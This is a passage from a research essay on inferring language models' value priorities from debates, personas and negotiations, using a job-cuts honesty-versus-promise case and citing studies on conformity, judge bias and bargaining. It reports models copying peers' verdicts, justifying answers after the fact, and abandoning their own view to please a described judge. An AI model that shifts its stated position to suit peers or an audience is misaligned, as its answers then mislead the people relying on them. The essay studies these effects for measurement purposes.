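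The Reddit debates fit the reply less well. Under both protocols, GPT-4.1 read explanations from the same opponents about the same disputes. It almost never changed its verdict if it had already answered, and very often adopted its opponent's if it hadn't. A good argument for silence should have some effect in either position. But these debates can't settle the matter, because every verdict came with its explanation.

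The obvious control is to show a model the verdict without its argument. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, did this with five copies of GPT-4o on multiple-choice exam questions. They took the questions on which the copies disagreed and had each copy answer again under three conditions, with no new information, with the other copies' answers, and with those answers and the reasoning behind them. With no new information, the copies changed their answers in 37% of cases, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. A study that counts every change as influence will therefore overstate influence, by an amount that varies with the model.

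In 29% of the cases where the model kept its answer under that control, it switched to another copy's answer after seeing the answers alone. In a further 15%, it switched only after seeing the reasoning. By this count, copying was about twice as common as persuasion. However, exam questions have right answers, so another solver's answer is some evidence of the right one even without the reasoning. In the job-cuts case, "stay silent" without an argument gives the model almost no reason to stay silent, and adopting it would be harder to defend.

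A model that changes its position only when it sees reasoning may still be responding to the appearance of an argument rather than its content. Hao and colleagues tested this on questions where GPT-4o had seemed easily misled. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw the answer alone, 78% when the answer came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87% when it came with a plausible but mistaken argument. The generic text thus accounted for more than half of the increase. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the generic text lowered adoption from 20% to 12%, while the mistaken argument raised it to 37%. DeepSeek's pattern is closer to what we should expect from a model that is open to reasons, even though the reasons here were bad.

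Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, extended such controls to value questions, which made up 800 of their 2,400 items. They measured a message's effect on a model that had answered X while another answered Y:

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

They computed *m* after the full message, its verdict alone, its reasoning alone, and no message. The effect of each part is the difference between its *m* and the no-message value. Reasoning generally moved the models more than verdicts alone did, although the balance varied by model.

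They also forced each model to answer right after it read the others' messages, before it could write any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer after reading the messages, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it changed its answer after reconsidering alone. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (52% against 35%). So the arguments a model reads can affect its answer, but the model often writes its explanation after the answer has already changed. If GPT-4.1 switches to "stay silent" and praises promise-keeping, that reasoning may not have caused the switch.

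These designs carry over to the job-cuts case with little change. A model first says "tell" on its own and then answers again in several separate runs:

| What the model reads first | What a switch to "stay silent" suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | The first answer was unsteady |
| "Stay silent", with no argument | Copying |
| "Stay silent", with text that gives no reason | Response to the look of an argument |
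| The argument about the promise, without a verdict | Persuasion, if a weak argument of the same length has less effect |
| The same argument from a different speaker | Deference, if the switch depends on who is speaking |

The last row matters because *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models' receptiveness depended on the political orientation of the person arguing, even when the defended position stayed the same. Another check is to ask the model again later. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) put eight unrelated exchanges between the persuasion and the second question. GPT and Mistral models kept a changed stance more often after persuasion than without it. A Llama model kept a changed stance most often when nobody had tried to persuade it, which again shows the need for a run without persuasion.

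A model can be open to reasons and still have a priority. If it puts honesty first, it should need a better argument to abandon "tell" than to adopt it. Researchers can test this by running the controls in both directions, with arguments of matched quality, and comparing how often the model switches each way. If it switches equally often in both directions, then even a thoughtful-looking transcript gives no sign of a priority.

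### How a weak leaning becomes a consensus

Conformity has a further effect when several similar models debate, because they can turn a slight shared leaning into near unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation that physicists use for magnets. Let *M* be the group's average verdict, from −1 (all say "tell") to +1 (all say "stay silent"). In simplified form, the next round's average is

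$$M_{t+1} = \tanh\left(k M_t + c\right), \qquad k = \frac{\lambda z}{T}$$

Here *c* is the leaning each model has on its own, λ is its conformity, *z* is the number of other models it sees, and *T* is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When *k* is below its critical value of 1, the group stays near its members' own leaning. Above 1, the leaning reinforces itself.

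If *c* = 0.1, 55% of the models say "stay silent" in the first round. With *k* = 0.5, the share rises to about 60% and stops there. With *k* = 2, it rises to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% over the next four rounds, even though these models are no more attached to promises than those with *k* = 0.5. In real groups of three to ten models, chance makes the threshold less sharp.

Okawa's experiments supported this. In the controlled tasks, models picked between two symbols or assigned a set of duties to "Jane" or "John". They saw only one another's choices, with no arguments that could persuade them. At low temperature, even a weak leaning grew into near-complete agreement within a few rounds. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek models weakened the effect but did not remove it. Mixing may help less when models take turns, since Sachdeva and van Nuenen's three different models agreed on almost everything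 in sequential debates.

Okawa also estimated each model's conformity from its debates, and the results are hard to reconcile with Sachdeva and van Nuenen's Reddit study. DeepSeek V3 was the most conforming model in Okawa's tests, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least conforming in the Reddit study. The two studies used different model versions, tasks and protocols, so it is probably better to treat conformity as specific to a model and setup than as a fixed trait.

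Batra and colleagues estimated that three copies of a model, after repeated rounds of debate, carry about as much information as one independent opinion. Three votes for "stay silent" at the end of such a debate should therefore count as roughly one. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) likewise found that excessive agreeableness between models ended disagreements before the group had reached a correct answer.

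### Scoring the debate as well as the verdict

If models can agree by copying each other, a researcher might look for signs of copying during the debate. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of the debate process. Each model states its stance in every round on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and a judge model rates the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1.

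Engagement is the average change of stance per model and round, weighted by the quality of the reasoning *q*:

$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)} \sum_{a=1}^{A} \sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t \,\left|x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}\right|$$

*A* is the number of models, *T* is now the number of rounds, and *x* is a stance. If one of three models moves from −1 to +1 once in a three-round debate, with reasoning rated 0.8, engagement is 1.6 / 6, or about 0.27. Responsiveness measures whether a model's stance moves closer to the rest of the group's position in the previous round. Influence asymmetry ranges from 0, when all models influence the others equally, to 1, when one model has all the influence. Balance is lower when the group converges suddenly or stances reverse repeatedly. A group that converges in one jump scores 0, and one that converges in three equal steps scores 0.67.

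To validate the measures, Pitre and colleagues asked people which of two debates on city planning or politics showed better deliberation. The four measures combined matched the annotators' choice 70–75% of the time, while consensus matched it only 51–57% of the time, little better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours the measures, because the researchers told annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are close to the qualities being measured.

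Using these measures to study values raises two further problems. First, a model with a firm priority for honesty would keep answering "tell" and get a low engagement score, as if it were dogmatic. Second, weighting by reasoning quality detects copying only when the model doesn't justify the copied verdict well. When Pitre and colleagues told models to agree without giving evidence, engagement fell sharply, as it should. But a model that copies a verdict and then writes a good justification for it would score well, and the forced answers in Batra and colleagues' experiment suggest that this happens often. Influence asymmetry is probably the most useful of the four measures for studying values, because it identifies debates in which one model's first verdict decided the outcome. A researcher can then count the other models' independent first answers instead of their final verdicts.

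## What can be inferred when a model is told which side to argue

When an experimenter assigns the sides of a debate, a model does not necessarily hold the view it defends. Readers may still mistakenly attribute that view to the model, as people do with one another even when they know that somebody else chose the side.

### How people read assigned arguments

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate the writer's true attitude. Some students read that the writer had chosen the side freely, and others read that the writer had been answering an exam question that specified the side. A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as the opening statement of a college debate, for which a team adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose it. Estimates could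 range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

| Setting | Who chose the side | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | The writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam | The instructor | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate | The writer | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate | The adviser | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Readers made some allowance for the assignment, but this only halved the gap. They knew the side had been assigned, since they rated these writers as having had very little choice. The effect persisted in a third experiment, on racial segregation, in which listeners heard the speaker being given a list of ready-made arguments. Park (2018) ran two further studies of this kind and concluded that the effect may come partly from the research method and partly from a real tendency to over-attribute.

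The readers had some reason to infer a writer's views even from an assigned essay because, as Jones and Harris point out, the writer still selects and organises the arguments. A good case for Castro suggests some familiarity with the subject, which a sympathiser is more likely to have. This reasoning hardly applies to a language model, because its training data include arguments for both sides of nearly every familiar question.

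The debate experiment also suggests that a judge model asked to guess what a debater really thinks might report its own opinion instead. When the adviser had assigned the pro-Castro side, readers' estimates of the debater's attitude closely followed their own attitudes to Castro (a correlation of 0.93, though among only seven readers). The essay and the assignment gave conflicting evidence, and the readers apparently fell back on their own opinions.

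### Why obeying an instruction reveals so little

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model ranks honesty above promise-keeping (*H*) or promise-keeping above honesty (*K*). Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence *E* on the odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(K \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid K)}$$

Suppose a model told to argue for telling does so in 99% of runs if it ranks honesty first and 97% if it ranks promise-keeping first. The ratio of these rates is 1.02, so reading the argument barely changes the odds that the model ranks promise-keeping first. Now suppose the model volunteers that breaking a promise is a serious wrong, and does this in 10% of runs if it ranks honesty first and 40% if it ranks promise-keeping first. One such concession multiplies those odds by four. A small departure from the assigned side is therefore much stronger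 evidence of the model's priorities than a long argument that follows the assignment.

Models follow an assigned stance closely. *Belief Engine* (2026) describes a system in which a separate program keeps a numerical stance for each agent and the model writes text to match it. A judge model that saw only the proposition and the text gave scores that correlated with the assigned stance at 0.959. The assigned stance therefore accounts for about 92% of the variation in the scores (0.959 squared). The remaining 8% includes noise and differences between topics, as well as any effect of the model's own views.

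The quality of a model's arguments also varies little between sides. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (*Arbiters of Ambivalence*, 2025) had five models write a short case for each side of questions on which people disagree, and had another copy of the same model score each case from 0 to 10. The winning and losing sides differed by only 1.13 points on average. But the judges gave most cases high scores, so the scale may hide some real differences.

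### Signals that survive an assignment

The assignment fixes the conclusion, but the model can still choose its arguments or refuse. It might refuse to argue that the colleague should stay silent, yet readily argue that she should tell. Refusing only one side is some evidence of a priority, although a rule about confidential information could also cause it. If the model refuses both sides, that shows only that it avoids the subject.

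Readers also infer attitudes from hedging. Jones and Harris included essays that balanced arguments for and against Castro. Readers rated the writer's attitude as less favorable to Castro when the adviser had asked for a pro-Castro speech (33) than when he had asked for an anti-Castro one (about 40). They treated half-hearted support as a sign of opposition, which is reasonable with people.

A model's half-hearted support for its assigned side may simply be an error. *Stance Drift* (2026) found that models often failed to preserve a position they were supposed to convey, and that changes to the prompt and format only partly helped. Some models lost track of negations, and some mistook a cautiously worded argument in favour for an argument against. A researcher who sees a model waver while defending "the colleague should not tell" should repeat the debate with "the colleague should keep the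 secret", which removes the negation. If the model stops wavering, the problem was the negation rather than the model's values.

Drift over a long exchange is another possible signal. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) tracked stances on a five-point scale in conversations with and without supporter and opposer roles. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral from either role, which shows a habit of moderation but not which side a model prefers. Unequal drift is more useful. If a model moves two points away from "stay silent" over ten turns but only half a point away from "tell", it probably leans towards honesty. The conversations without roles provide a check. Each model settled at its own level in them, and a model with a real leaning should drift towards that level from both sides.

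Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) ran the first thorough test of the idea in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had a model invent background stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat characters, who then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant was told only "You are an American" and represented the model's default view. After each round, every participant rated how serious the issue was from 0 to 10, without seeing anyone's earlier ratings.

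The default participant barely moved, while the partisans drifted towards it. On three of the four topics, the default participant started closer to the Democrat, so the Republican moved the most. The drift continued when the researchers removed the default participant, and even when two Republicans talked only to each other. People behaved differently in an experiment with British voters, where like-minded groups became more extreme.

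The researchers then changed the default itself by training the Mistral 7B model on 2,000 answers it had written in a Republican role. Its default rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to 0.4 in the strongest version. After this kind of training, the partisans' ratings moved in the same direction, although their background stories had not changed. This is good evidence that the default influenced the roles, because the researchers changed the default directly instead of relying on a correlation. The evidence comes from ratings, though, and *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) recommends an external judge because a model's ratings of its own attitude may be biased. The models were also small or are now old. In the 2026 conversations, Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

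Experimenters often remove these signals on purpose to keep the debaters opposed. A common instruction tells debaters that they may not concede or abandon their stance. Radharapu and colleagues used a second copy of the model as a critic to make sure that neither side gave ground. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to one general line of argument, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on a shared position. This requirement is sensible when testing whether debate helps a judge find the truth, but in a test of values the convergence would be the most interesting result.

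### The parts of a debate score

If concessions are off the table, the main remaining signal is how well a model performs on each side. A win rate has at least five parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{skill} + \text{ease} + \text{pull} + \text{lean} + \text{order}$$

Skill is how well the debater argues in general. Ease is how strong the arguments for a side are. Pull is the extra success the debater has on a side because it favours that side. Lean is the judge's preference for a side, and order is the benefit of speaking first or last. Of these five, only pull concerns the debater's values.

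Suppose models A and B debate cases like the job cuts, against the same opponents and before the same judge, and each speaks first half of the time. A wins 70% of its debates when it defends honesty and 40% when it defends promise-keeping. B wins 55% and 45%. Subtracting one of a model's scores from the other removes skill and order, which are the same on both sides:

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{(\text{ease}_H - \text{ease}_P) + (\text{lean}_H - \text{lean}_P)}_{\text{shared by A and B}} + \underbrace{(\text{pull}_H - \text{pull}_P)}_{\text{specific to the model}}$$

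The gap is 30 points for A and 10 for B. It looks as if both models favour honesty, A more strongly. But nobody knows the size of the shared part, and each row below fits the four win rates equally well:

| Shared advantage of honesty | A's net pull | B's net pull | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30 towards honesty | 10 towards honesty | Both favour honesty |
| 20 points | 10 towards honesty | 10 towards promise-keeping | They disagree |
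| 40 points | 10 towards promise-keeping | 30 towards promise-keeping | Both favour promise-keeping |

Only the 20-point difference between the models stays constant. Assigned debates can therefore show that A favours honesty more than B, but cannot by themselves show that either model puts honesty first. Running more debates doesn't help, because the shared part is the same in all of them.

Even the 20-point difference takes a large sample to detect. With 100 debates behind each of the four win rates, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 19 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from zero. With 400 debates behind each, the margin falls to about 10. Percentages are also hard to compare near the ends of the scale, where a model that already wins 95% of its debates has little room to gain. Log-odds avoid this problem, and on that scale the gaps are 1.25 and 0.40, a difference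 of 0.85.

The word "pull" also overstates what is left over, which may not reflect a preference. If A's training data contained many eloquent defences of honesty and few of discretion, A would argue better for honesty without favouring it. A researcher needs a measurement from outside the debate to connect the pull with a priority.

### Debaters with known baselines

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, began with such a measurement. Their 300 questions were mostly moral dilemmas, plus 50 matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question five times to establish their baselines. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any question on which a model's answer changed. Only 145 questions remained, so the results concern firm leanings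 and may not hold for weaker ones.

The judge personas strongly affected which side the models chose to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their baseline far more often with such a description than without one. Claude and Gemini did so more often when they faced the judge alone, while the two OpenAI models did so more often when they also faced an opponent. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and had instructions to be objective.

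A model that picks "stay silent" to suit a judge who is said to value confidentiality may still put honesty first. The choice is better evidence of the model's own priorities when the prompt doesn't mention a judge, and better still when it doesn't mention winning either. The prompts without a persona still told the model to convince the judge, although the models rarely departed from their baselines under those prompts.

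In the main debates, each pair of models argued both sides of every question, with three turns each. The two debaters wrote simultaneously, and the judge read each debate twice, with the arguments in either order, which made 24 judgments per question. Carro and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into one number. A player rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with this probability:

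$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

The ratings were +111 for o3, +13 for Claude, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini. By the formula, o3 should beat Gemini 76% of the time, and it won 80%. Because every model argued both sides, these ratings mainly reflect skill.

To look for something like pull, the researchers treated each model as two players, one that defended the model's baseline and one that argued against it. The baseline player had the higher rating in all four cases. When a single model argued alone and the judge questioned it, models also won more often with their baseline side, whether they had chosen it or been assigned it. Models that switched sides to suit the fictional judge therefore tended to do worse as a result.

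GPT-5-chat compared the quality of pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the baseline side and one against it, without being told which was which. It more often rated the argument against the baseline as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Models also attacked their opponent more when they argued against their baseline. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and tends to produce longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far it extends to AI systems. A simpler possible explanation is that the baseline side was often more obvious, so the other side needed a more careful case. Whatever the reason, a researcher who inferred priorities from argument quality would reach the opposite conclusion from one who used win rates.

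Speaking order also mattered in a separate set of sequential debates, where the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. These debates are also weaker evidence about sides. When two models chose opposite sides, each kept its side in the rerun, so neither had to defend the other's position.

### Whether a shared leaning explains the persuasion result

The judge's own preference could also explain the finding that models persuade better on their baseline side. If all four debaters and the judge favour the same answer, the baseline side is the side the judge already prefers, and it would win even if the debaters' leanings had no effect on their arguments.

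On average, the judge picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its 24 judgments. Random picks would give about 58%, because 24 random picks rarely split evenly. When models took turns, the figure was 85.9% over 12 judgments. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, but they did not measure them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Assume that the judge picks its preferred side 85% of the time, regardless of who argues, and that this is the debaters' baseline side on 80% of the questions. The baseline side then wins

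$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.71$$

of the debates, with no pull at all. On the Elo scale, that is an advantage of about 155 points, more than the 98 points between o3 and Claude. If the judge agreed with the debaters on only half of the questions, the advantage would disappear.

The models probably agreed well over half the time. Many of the questions were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to acquit a guilty defendant. The researchers also sorted the questions by the moral norm the models put first, which suggests that the four models usually put the same one first. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that the value profiles of ten models converged in both Chinese and English.

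There is also evidence that this judge takes sides. Radharapu and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 43 moral dilemmas that divide people, from one of the collections that Carro and colleagues used. It called 40% of them debatable when it answered the question directly, but declared a tie in 1% when it judged a debate between two copies of itself. On disputes from the same Reddit community that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, the figures were 79% and 3.5%. The other models usually became less neutral as judges too, although Llama 3.1 8B sometimes became more neutral. A model that seems neutral when it answers a question therefore may not be neutral when it judges a debate about it.

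Radharapu and colleagues also varied the debaters while keeping the same judge. They found that the judge declared ties at nearly the same rate with large and small models, and concluded that judges keep their initial stance regardless of which models argue. The tie rate doesn't show which side won, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly, but it is consistent with the 84.5% figure.

The quality ratings support the same conclusion. If models argued better for what they believed, GPT-5-chat should have rated their arguments for the baseline side higher. It rated them lower, but they still won, as one would expect if the advantage came from the side or the judge. The objection is not conclusive, because arguments that are each clear and relevant can still be unpersuasive as a whole debate.

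When the models took turns, the gap between the two players was small for o3 and Gemini but large for GPT-4o and Claude. This is hard to explain by a leaning that all the models share equally, which would give all four similar gaps. As with models A and B, the difference between gaps is informative. But the gaps would also differ if some models agreed with the judge more often than others did. This could explain Claude's large gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 and the judge came from the same developer. There is no equally obvious reason to expect it of GPT-4o.

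A better test would use questions that two models answer differently before being assigned a side. Suppose model A answers "tell" and model B answers "stay silent". Each then defends both sides against a third model, before the same judge. If defending "tell" rather than "stay silent" raises A's win rate more than B's, and this holds over many questions, the difference can't be explained by the judge favouring one side or by one side being easier to defend. The 2025 experiment shows that models won more often when defending their baseline side, but until someone runs this test, it remains open whether favouring a side made them better at defending it.

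### Personas that change the verdict

An experimenter can also assign a side indirectly, by giving the model a character to play and letting it pick the side that character would take. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 characters for *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, who differed in age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality. Four models played these characters and judged 131 relationship disputes on a scale from 1 (the person telling the story is to blame) to 5 (the others are). The researchers chose disputes on which human ratings averaged 3.

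Ideology and personality had the largest effects. Libertarian-left characters blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right characters most. Conservative characters put more weight on loyalty and authority, and liberal ones on care and fairness. If a researcher gave a model a conservative character in the job-cuts case, the model might defend the promise out of loyalty, but the researcher would learn mainly what the model associates with conservatives.

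Even so, the characters did not completely hide the model's own view. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of characters scored below 3, so the persona changed how much the model blamed the narrator but not whom it blamed more. Qwen3 more often blamed the other people involved. A researcher also cannot recover a model's unprompted view by averaging over many characters. GPT-4o blamed the narrator less without a persona (2.86) than with any group of characters, whereas Llama and Qwen3 blamed the narrator more without one.

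Making the model a party to the dispute had a stronger effect:

| Perspective | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |
| Midpoint of the two parties | 2.56 | 3.06 |

Both models shifted the blame to the other party, as role performance predicts. The midpoint in the last row removes this effect if the two roles shift the score by equal amounts in opposite directions. GPT-4o's midpoint is still below 3 and close to its score as an observer, which suggests a leaning that persists even though the roles mask it. Llama's midpoint is almost exactly neutral, so the leaning it showed as an observer does not persist across the roles. That leaning was already fragile, since reversing the order of the two answers moved Llama's score from 2.71 to 3.05. The same change moved GPT-4o's score only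 from 2.72 to 2.59.

The same calculation works for the job-cuts case. A model can answer once as the worried employee and once as the manager who asked for secrecy, and the researcher can compare the midpoint of those two answers with the model's answer as an outsider. Assigning a model an interest in a bargaining experiment poses the same problem.

Liu, Song and colleagues also had characters debate for up to five rounds when they disagreed. Characters with low openness and low agreeableness reached agreement less often and, when they did, were more likely to end with their own first answer. A concession by a model playing a character therefore partly reflects the character. Confidence was no better a signal, because the probability that a model gave to its chosen rating rose during the debate whether or not the rating had changed.

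Reversing the speaking order made no significant difference to confidence or agreement in these debates. The debates had no judge, and speaking last may be an advantage only when there is one.

### A counterbalanced design

A counterbalanced experiment varies each unwanted influence in a fixed pattern, so that the influences cancel or the researcher can estimate them. For assigned debates about honesty and promise-keeping, it could look like this:

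| Feature | What it deals with |
|---|---|
| Every model defends both sides of every story | General debating skill |
| Every pairing runs in both speaking orders | The advantage of the first or last word |
| The models under comparison face the same opponents | The opponents' skill and leanings |
| Several judges, with their own verdicts on record | The judge's lean |
| A condition with no assigned side | Whether the pull matches a priority |

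Four models make six pairs. With two ways to assign the sides and two speaking orders, each story needs 24 debates, and 48 stories need 1,152. To compare models A and B, the researcher counts only their debates against the other two models, because A cannot debate itself. That leaves 192 debates per model and side. The margin of error on the 20-point difference in the earlier example would be about 14 points. The true margin is somewhat wider, because debates about the same story tend to have similar outcomes.

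Adding judges doesn't reduce this margin much, because they all read the same transcripts. The reason to use several is to include judges who lean different ways. Each judge should first give a verdict on every story without a debate, and the panel should include judges on both sides. Carro and colleagues (2026) did something similar with questions that have right answers. About half of their judges started with a correct general belief and half with a wrong one, so that the study could show debates moving judges in both directions. Human judges went from 41% correct before a debate to 58% after it. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Including some people on the panel would therefore make it less likely to repeat a leaning that the models share.

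If A's honesty gap stays 20 points larger than B's both with judges who lean towards telling and with judges who lean towards silence, the judges' lean probably doesn't explain the difference. If the difference appears with only one kind of judge, the score is more a measure of what that kind of judge rewards. Even with balanced judges, we don't know how easy each side is to argue, so the zero point has to be set another way.

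In the condition with no assigned side, each model answers every story alone, several times, before any debate. Some runs should allow a neutral answer and others forbid it. GPT-4o was neutral on 73% of the Reddit disputes when Radharapu and colleagues offered that option, and on 21% when they did not. The models can then discuss the same stories in an open debate, with their first answers on record. In the debates with assigned sides, half of the runs could drop the rule against conceding, which would show what each model concedes when it is allowed to.

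Suppose A answers "tell" in 80% of its runs alone and B in 40%. A's larger honesty gap would then match its baseline and probably be connected with a priority. If the baselines were reversed, A would be better than B at arguing for honesty but less inclined to choose it. Researchers should then use the baseline to judge which value A puts first in these stories, because the debate score would measure eloquence.

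## Reading priorities from concessions in negotiation

A model's baseline shows which value it usually puts first, but not how much of the other value it would give up. Negotiation could measure this, because each trade shows how much of one value an agent gives up to gain some of the other.

### What a trade implies

Suppose an agent for the colleague in the job-cuts case bargains with an agent for the employee over two terms, disclosure and confidentiality. Disclosure serves honesty and runs from 0 (the employee learns nothing) to 4 (she learns that her own job will go). Confidentiality serves what is left of the promise by keeping the news from spreading, and runs from 0 (she may tell anyone) to 3 (she tells nobody and does nothing that would give the news away). If confidentiality meant telling the employee less, the two terms would be one scale and the agents would have nothing to trade.

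The employee's agent offers a choice of two packages. Package A has disclosure 3 and confidentiality 1, and package B has disclosure 1 and confidentiality 2. The colleague's agent takes B, which means two steps less disclosure for one step more confidentiality. Assume that it values a package by adding up the steps, with a fixed weight for each term:

$$U = w_D D + w_C C$$

Choosing B over A then implies

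$$w_D + 2w_C \ \geq\ 3w_D + w_C \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_C \geq 2w_D$$

A step of confidentiality counts at least twice as much as a step of disclosure. If the agent refuses to give up three steps of disclosure for one of confidentiality, then confidentiality counts at most three times as much. A few more offers would narrow the range.

The ratio depends on how the researcher defined the steps. If each step of disclosure were half as large, a ratio of two would become four. Researchers can use the ratio to compare two models on the same scale, but a ratio of two doesn't mean that a model cares twice as much about promises as about honesty.

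It also matters that both packages were available. In most negotiations, an agent has only one offer to consider, and its own last proposal has just been rejected. If the employee's agent had offered only B, an acceptance would show that the colleague's agent preferred B to no deal, but it would reveal very little about the weights. A researcher who wants exchange rates should therefore have the other side offer two packages at a time.

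Fixed weights may be the wrong way to describe a model's priorities. In *PieArena*, a benchmark built from business-school negotiation exercises, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) note that real preferences can be non-linear and that people treat some trade-offs, such as money against safety, as taboo. An agent that refuses to say anything false, however much confidentiality it would gain, has no exchange rate between honesty and confidentiality. Averaging its refusals with its other trades would produce a number that doesn't describe its preferences.

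The most important assumption in inferring priorities from concessions is that the agent bargains according to its own priority weights. Researchers can test this by assigning the weights themselves and checking whether they can recover them from the deals.

### Whether agents follow the weights they have

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery, model and warranty. For each negotiation, they drew random weights for the buyer and the seller and turned them into a list that marked terms as critical, important or flexible. They also varied which agents received a similar list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations per condition. In the scores below, 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

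| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The agents understood each other's priorities well. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's priorities was correct. Sellers reached that accuracy more slowly. But when the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse, because the seller used the information mainly to accommodate the buyer.

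The agreements didn't follow the assigned weights closely either. In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price was only weakly related to the weight either side gave to price, but strongly related to the first price proposed.

Concessions on the other terms would mislead a researcher even more. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Prices differed by less than $1,000 between sellers who gave way on the model or interior and sellers who got their way. The researchers had assigned the sellers a weight on interiors, but someone following the reasoning above would conclude that those who gave up their preferred interior had none, because they didn't get a much higher price in return.

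In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues made each agent write down something to concede and something to demand in return before every offer. When both sides were informed, this did not make the deals more efficient, and it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. Each trade made sense on its own, but the trades often worked against each other. For example, one buyer offered a larger down payment for a better trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories in exchange for taking the allowance back.

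The main results also held with DeepSeek-R1, although its buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's. Both models date from 2025. Some features of the setup made the weights hard to detect. The agents' lists gave tiers instead of numbers, so two buyers with quite different weights on price could be given the same instruction. Price made up only 17% of the buyer's total on average. The walk-away point was the worst feasible contract, and the prompts told agents that any deal above it was better than none, which comes close to telling them to concede.

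Assigned interests have a clearer effect when the prompt states them as numbers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment. Each agent was given both sides' patience, a number that sets how fast a deal loses value with each extra round. Buyers received 70.9% of the gains on average when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40.2% when the seller was much more patient. The experimental design explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, so the assigned interests had a real but weak effect on the deals.

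### Swapping the opening and the weights

Cosentino and colleagues did not set the opening prices themselves, so the link between first and final price is only a correlation. A strong correlation can also come from sensible bargaining. In Liang and Xu's game, only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high. Buyers who moved first asked for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, and these openings correlated with the final quantity at 0.911. The buyer's knowledge of demand explains both the opening and the final quantity, so the opening need not have influenced the other party.

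*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining* provides some experimental evidence, because its researchers did change the opening.

In that 2026 paper, GPT and Gemini models bargained over a camera that the seller first priced at either $550 or $520. The higher opening price generally led to a higher final price, and final prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer. But moving first isn't always an advantage. In Liang and Xu's game, buyers received 54.1% of the gains when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't.

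A researcher can separate the two influences by changing the opening and the weights independently. In the job-cuts case, the employee's agent would open with a fixed message that asks for either disclosure 4 or disclosure 1. The colleague's agent would have weights that favour either honesty or the promise. Suppose the average disclosure in the final deals is as follows:

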